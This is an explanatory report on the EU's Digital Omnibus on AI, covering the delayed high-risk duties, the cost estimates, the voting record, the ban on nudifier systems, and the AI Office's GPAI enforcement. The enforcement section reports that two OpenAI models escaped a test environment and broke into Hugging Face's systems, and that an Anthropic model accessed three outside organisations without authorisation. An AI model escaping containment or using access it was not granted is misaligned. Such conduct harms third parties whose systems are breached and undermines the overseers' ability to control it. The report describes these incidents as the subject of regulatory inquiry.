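The European Commission published its proposal, COM(2025) 836, under the name Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change would make the start of the high-risk duties depend on a Commission decision.

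The Commission would first have to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission writes itself) or Commission guidelines. Annex III duties would start six months after the Commission's decision and Annex I duties 12 months after it. With or without a decision, Annex III duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 and Annex I duties no later than 2 August 2028.

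| Commission's decision | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

In the second row, six months from the decision would be 1 March 2028, so the latest date applies instead. A decision after 2 June 2027 could not affect the Annex III date, and one after 2 August 2027 could not affect the Annex I date. The longest possible delay was 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I systems. If CEN-CENELEC kept to its new schedule and the Commission acted at once, Annex III duties could begin around the middle of 2027, only about ten months after the original date.

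Missing standards were the main reason for the delay, but the Commission could end it on the basis of its own guidelines, even if the standards were still unfinished. The proposal set no test for what counted as "adequate".

A less noticed provision would make the delay permanent for some systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The Act already contained this exemption, but the proposal moved its cut-off along with the start date. The proposal also clarified that a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can keep selling identical ones. A firm that launched a hiring system in autumn 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't significantly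 change the design. Frequent software updates limit this loophole, but only if they count as significant changes.

Other parts of the proposal changed the duties themselves:

- **Marking AI-generated content.** From 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that a machine can detect it. Systems already on the market by then would get six more months, until 2 February 2027, because adding the marking to an existing system is difficult.
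- **AI literacy.** Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had been under a duty to ensure that their staff understood them well enough. Under the proposal, the Commission and member states would merely encourage this. The staff who oversee high-risk systems would still need training.
- **Registration.** A provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, would no longer have to enter it in a public EU database. Armangau and Genovese reported that self-assessment would replace a national authority's evaluation, but providers already made this judgement themselves. The real loss was public notice that they had made it.
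- **Bias testing.** The Act's permission to process sensitive data when testing for bias would extend from high-risk systems to all AI systems and models. This is one of the few places where the proposal dealt directly with the overlap with the GDPR that Draghi had criticised in 2024.

The AI Office would gain power as the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and of those built into very large online platforms and search engines. AI in Annex I products would stay with national authorities. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that would come under the Office. The Commission expected at least 230 such systems and up to 100 more on platforms, and wanted 53 additional full-time staff. OpenAI and Google would deal with one regulator instead of up to 27, but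 that regulator would be better able to stand up to them than a small national office with one AI specialist.

The proposal did not postpone the duties of GPAI model providers, which the Commission described as "already applicable". It also left the compute threshold unchanged.

### What the Commission expected to save

The European Commission's announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity law. For the AI proposal alone, the Commission estimated savings of €297.2–433.2 million a year.

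More than half of this comes from the literacy duty, not the delay. The Commission's staff took 222,750 companies that use AI and assumed that the duty cost each of them €1,000 a year, which gives €222.75 million. The number of companies is based on official statistics, but the €1,000 is little more than a guess.

The delay would save an estimated €68–204 million a year. This estimate assumes that compliance and verification costs under the high-risk rules would be 34% higher without standards. With standards, the 2021 estimate put compliance at no more than €100–500 million a year, plus €100 million for verification.

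The 34% comes from the survey that the Commission opened on the day of Draghi's speech. It went to companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and 44 replied. A fifth of those who answered the question on costs expected an increase of more than 80%, another 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest could not say. These shares average 34% only if one counts those who gave no figure as expecting no increase, so the estimate may be too low. Judging by the percentages, only 15 or 30 companies seem to have answered this question, very few for a calculation about the whole EU.

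The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that the Commission's estimate counted only savings and ignored costs such as what governments would have to spend on promoting AI literacy in place of companies. The Commission had said that adjustment costs would be limited because the changes were narrow.

The estimate also does not show that lower costs would produce more innovation. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a note for the European Parliament, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who points out that Europe had very little technology regulation when Google and Meta were founded and still produced no equivalent of either.

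### The first objections

The movable date bothered businesses as well as lawyers. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* argued that companies faced a "moving target" because the Commission could start a six-month countdown at any time. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025), from a society of technology lawyers, warned that the uncertain timing could add complexity.

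The Commission replied that the flexibility was limited because the latest possible dates were known. A fixed date could also repeat the original mistake if the standards were delayed again. Business groups disagreed about fixed dates, as Niestadt (2026) shows in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. CCIA Europe wanted them, while SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the rules' start date tied to standards and guidance. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Parliament and the Council later chose fixed dates.

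Consumer groups worried about the people the rules were meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The Commission said in its proposal that it did not expect the changes to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, but its staff conceded that the new timetable could delay the Act's benefits. They called the delay "proportionate" because applying the rules without standards or authorities in place might be impossible or extremely costly.

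That reply is reasonable for systems that need outside testing, since there might be nobody to do it. It is weaker for duties such as keeping logs or arranging human oversight, which a company can begin to meet without a finished standard. The Commission could have let some duties start on time, but it proposed to delay them all together.

A delay also treats companies unequally. The Jacques Delors Centre pointed out that firms which had already paid to adapt to the August 2026 rules might now face further costs. Consumer associations and some standards bodies had warned during the consultations that slowing down would discourage investment in compliance. But many of the firms that had prepared early wanted help too. In the survey of companies that had pledged to prepare early, over half named the late standards as a difficulty. A firm that builds its compliance system before the standard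 exists may have to rebuild part of it.

The hardest objection to answer was that the Commission had not done a full impact assessment. The Commission argued that its amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". But there were several obvious options, including a fixed date, a shorter delay and a delay for only some duties. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment when it can choose between policies.

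The Commission did consult the public, receiving 718 responses in the spring and 513 over four weeks from 16 September. This partly met the NGOs' July request, though many respondents had told the Commission not to delay the rules. A full assessment would have taken time that the Commission scarcely had. Members of Parliament from the left and centre were already announcing their opposition, and if Parliament and the Council failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the Annex III duties would start on the original date, without standards to explain them.

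## December 2025 to December 2026: the delay becomes law

Parliament and the Council had a little over eight months to agree on the Commission's proposal before the Annex III duties were due to begin. Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara led Parliament's work on its own position, which took four of those months. According to Parliament's announcement, its members voted on 26 March 2026 by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a delay with fixed dates. They also wanted to ban "nudifier" systems, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

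Talks with the Council failed in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, and it entered into force on 27 July.

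If the legislators had missed the 2 August deadline, the old date would have applied automatically. A company selling a hiring or credit-scoring system would have had to meet the high-risk requirements without a harmonised standard and, in many countries, without a clear authority to ask. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. That figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

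Companies had to plan for months without knowing which date would apply. A firm that stopped preparing in November 2025 was relying on a deal that nearly came too late, though weak enforcement would probably have limited the consequences if the deal had been late.

### The vote of 16 June

Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the vote down by political group:

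| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
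| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The ECR and the two far-right groups accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain because the law did not simplify the rules enough. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected outright and lost by 468 votes to 135.

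The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", as Pisonero Hernández reports, but they welcomed the ban on nudifiers. Most Greens then voted for the law. Members had to accept or reject the delay and the ban together, so the 423 votes are a poor measure of how many wanted the delay.

The French vote was the oddest, because France's digital minister had backed a 12-month delay in November, yet only seven of the 73 French members who took part voted in favour and 57 abstained. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the abstainers included most of the French liberals and Socialists as well as members further to the right.

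### What Parliament and the Council changed

The legislators blamed the postponement of the high-risk rules on the "delayed preparation of standards" by European standards bodies and the failure of member states to set up their authorities and testing arrangements on time. In recital 2, an introductory paragraph of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they wrote that these delays had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The recital does not mention competition with the United States or China.

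| Rule | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
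| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI providers | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission enforcement against GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |

Parliament and the Council wanted legal certainty, so they dropped the Commission's trigger and fixed the start dates at the latest the Commission's proposal had allowed. The high-risk rules therefore cannot start early. The Annex III duties will begin in December 2027 even if every standard is ready a year before.

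Under Recital 40, the Commission should have guidance and other support in place "in due time". If it does not, the duties still start unless the legislators amend the Act again.

The legislators conceded less on marking. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 got four months to add machine-readable marks to their output. The Commission had proposed six months and Parliament three. Systems launched since that date have had to comply from the start.

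They also rejected or softened two of the Commission's cuts. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to ensure AI literacy among their staff, a change that accounted for more than half of its estimated savings. The final law still obliges companies to "take measures to support" literacy, though they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Companies could do this fairly cheaply, but the saving must be smaller than the Commission's estimate, which assumed that the whole cost would disappear. The Commission had also proposed that providers who judge that their Annex III system is not high-risk should no longer have to enter it in the public database. The final law keeps that requirement but asks for less information than before.

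### The new bans

The Commission had proposed no new prohibitions, but Parliament pressed for one after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The law bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

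A ban on every system capable of producing such images would have caught most image generators, so the legislators had to draw a narrower line. A provider breaks the law in two cases:

- The system is meant to produce the material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent this.

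A person or company using a system breaks the law only by using it for that purpose. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a badly protected image generator therefore does not break the law, but the company that sells the generator might. That will depend largely on what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard. The recitals suggest measures such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse requests, and checking its output. They also tie adequacy to the state of the art, so the standard should rise as protection improves.

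### Machinery and other products

The new law moves machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, alongside each product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the EU writes similar requirements into the product's own law, and most of the Act does not apply directly.

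A maker of industrial robots will therefore deal mainly with the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that give protection "consistent" with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time and faithfully, manufacturers will have one set of rules and workers should be about as well protected as before. If it is late, AI safety components in machines could escape the high-risk requirements for a while, which the legislators said they wanted to avoid.

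Other products stay in Section A, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can then limit the makers' matching duties under the AI Act. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to implementing acts for this, but the law requires delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block.

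The law also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For manufacturers, the law does more than delay the rules, because it could permanently take some products out of the high-risk category.

It also eases the bottleneck in approving testing bodies. Bodies that already certify products under Section A laws can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for a separate designation under the AI Act.

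### The AI Office begins to enforce the GPAI rules

In Parliament's press release on the June vote, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". According to the same release, most of the Act's provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026. The legislators did not change the duties of GPAI providers or the compute threshold for systemic risk, and on 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties through the AI Office.

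The Office can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The amending law also put it in charge of AI systems such as ChatGPT, broadly as the Commission had proposed. For these systems, it can inspect offices, copy records and impose daily penalties until a company complies. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including border control, law enforcement and much of finance.

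It is unclear whether the Office has enough people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The law promises the Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. The Office can also draw on outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and new channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

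The first test came almost immediately, after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

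On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 companies (Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

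Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who had told reporters in July 2025 that there was no pause, was blunter in September 2026. He said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first remark was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules were still more than a year away, but it fairly described the GPAI rules.

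In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer. The requests covered the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

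Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the GPAI duties apply to models on the EU market, while the OpenAI models were in a test environment. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If the Act does not cover models under test, the Office would have no authority during some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

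In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month (Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026)). As of 6 December, the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

That is a modest record for four months, but the Office could have done much less if the Commission had granted the two-year pause that companies requested in July 2025. The GPAI duties would then have started in August 2027, too late for the Office to use them to question anyone about the events of summer 2026.

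### Verdicts on the law

Lawyers who advise companies were mostly relieved. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* welcomes the clarity of the May agreement and the extra time it gives businesses to study guidelines and standards.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. She is largely right about Annex III systems. A company selling hiring software faces much the same requirements as before, with 16 more months to prepare. Her criticism fits manufacturers less well, because the machinery change and the narrower definition of a safety component alter which rules apply to them.

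Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what was wrong with the Act. If the requirements are excessive, as Raposo believes, they will still be excessive in December 2027. If the main problem was that nobody had written the standards, the delay gives companies the time they needed, provided that someone uses it to finish the standards.

Critics on the other side told Reuters that Europe was caving in to Big Tech. The final text gives that charge limited support. The largest American developers did not get the lighter GPAI rules they wanted, and the AI Office gained powers over their products. Companies that make or sell high-risk systems gained most. They include many European manufacturers and banks, although American firms sell such systems too.

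The stronger complaint is that people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits must wait longer for the Act's protection. For some systems they may wait indefinitely, because legislators kept the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

### Before December 2027

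The Commission said in May that the new timetable would help ensure that standards were ready before the high-risk rules applied (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. If they do, companies will have about a year to use them before the Annex III duties begin. But companies that follow a standard will be presumed to comply only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and waiting for that could use up part of the year.

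The standards bodies will also have more work, because the new law tells the Commission to request further standards to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their own product laws together. Some official guidance will also arrive late. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how companies should combine the two sets of rules, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the Annex III duties start.

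Pressure for deeper cuts is likely to continue. The ECR and the groups to its right already think the law cuts too little, and the treatment of machinery gives makers of other products a precedent to cite. Their next opportunity may be the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of how the EU's digital laws work together, due in early 2027. It will come before any company has to comply with the high-risk rules, so the reviewers will have to judge those rules largely on forecasts of their cost.
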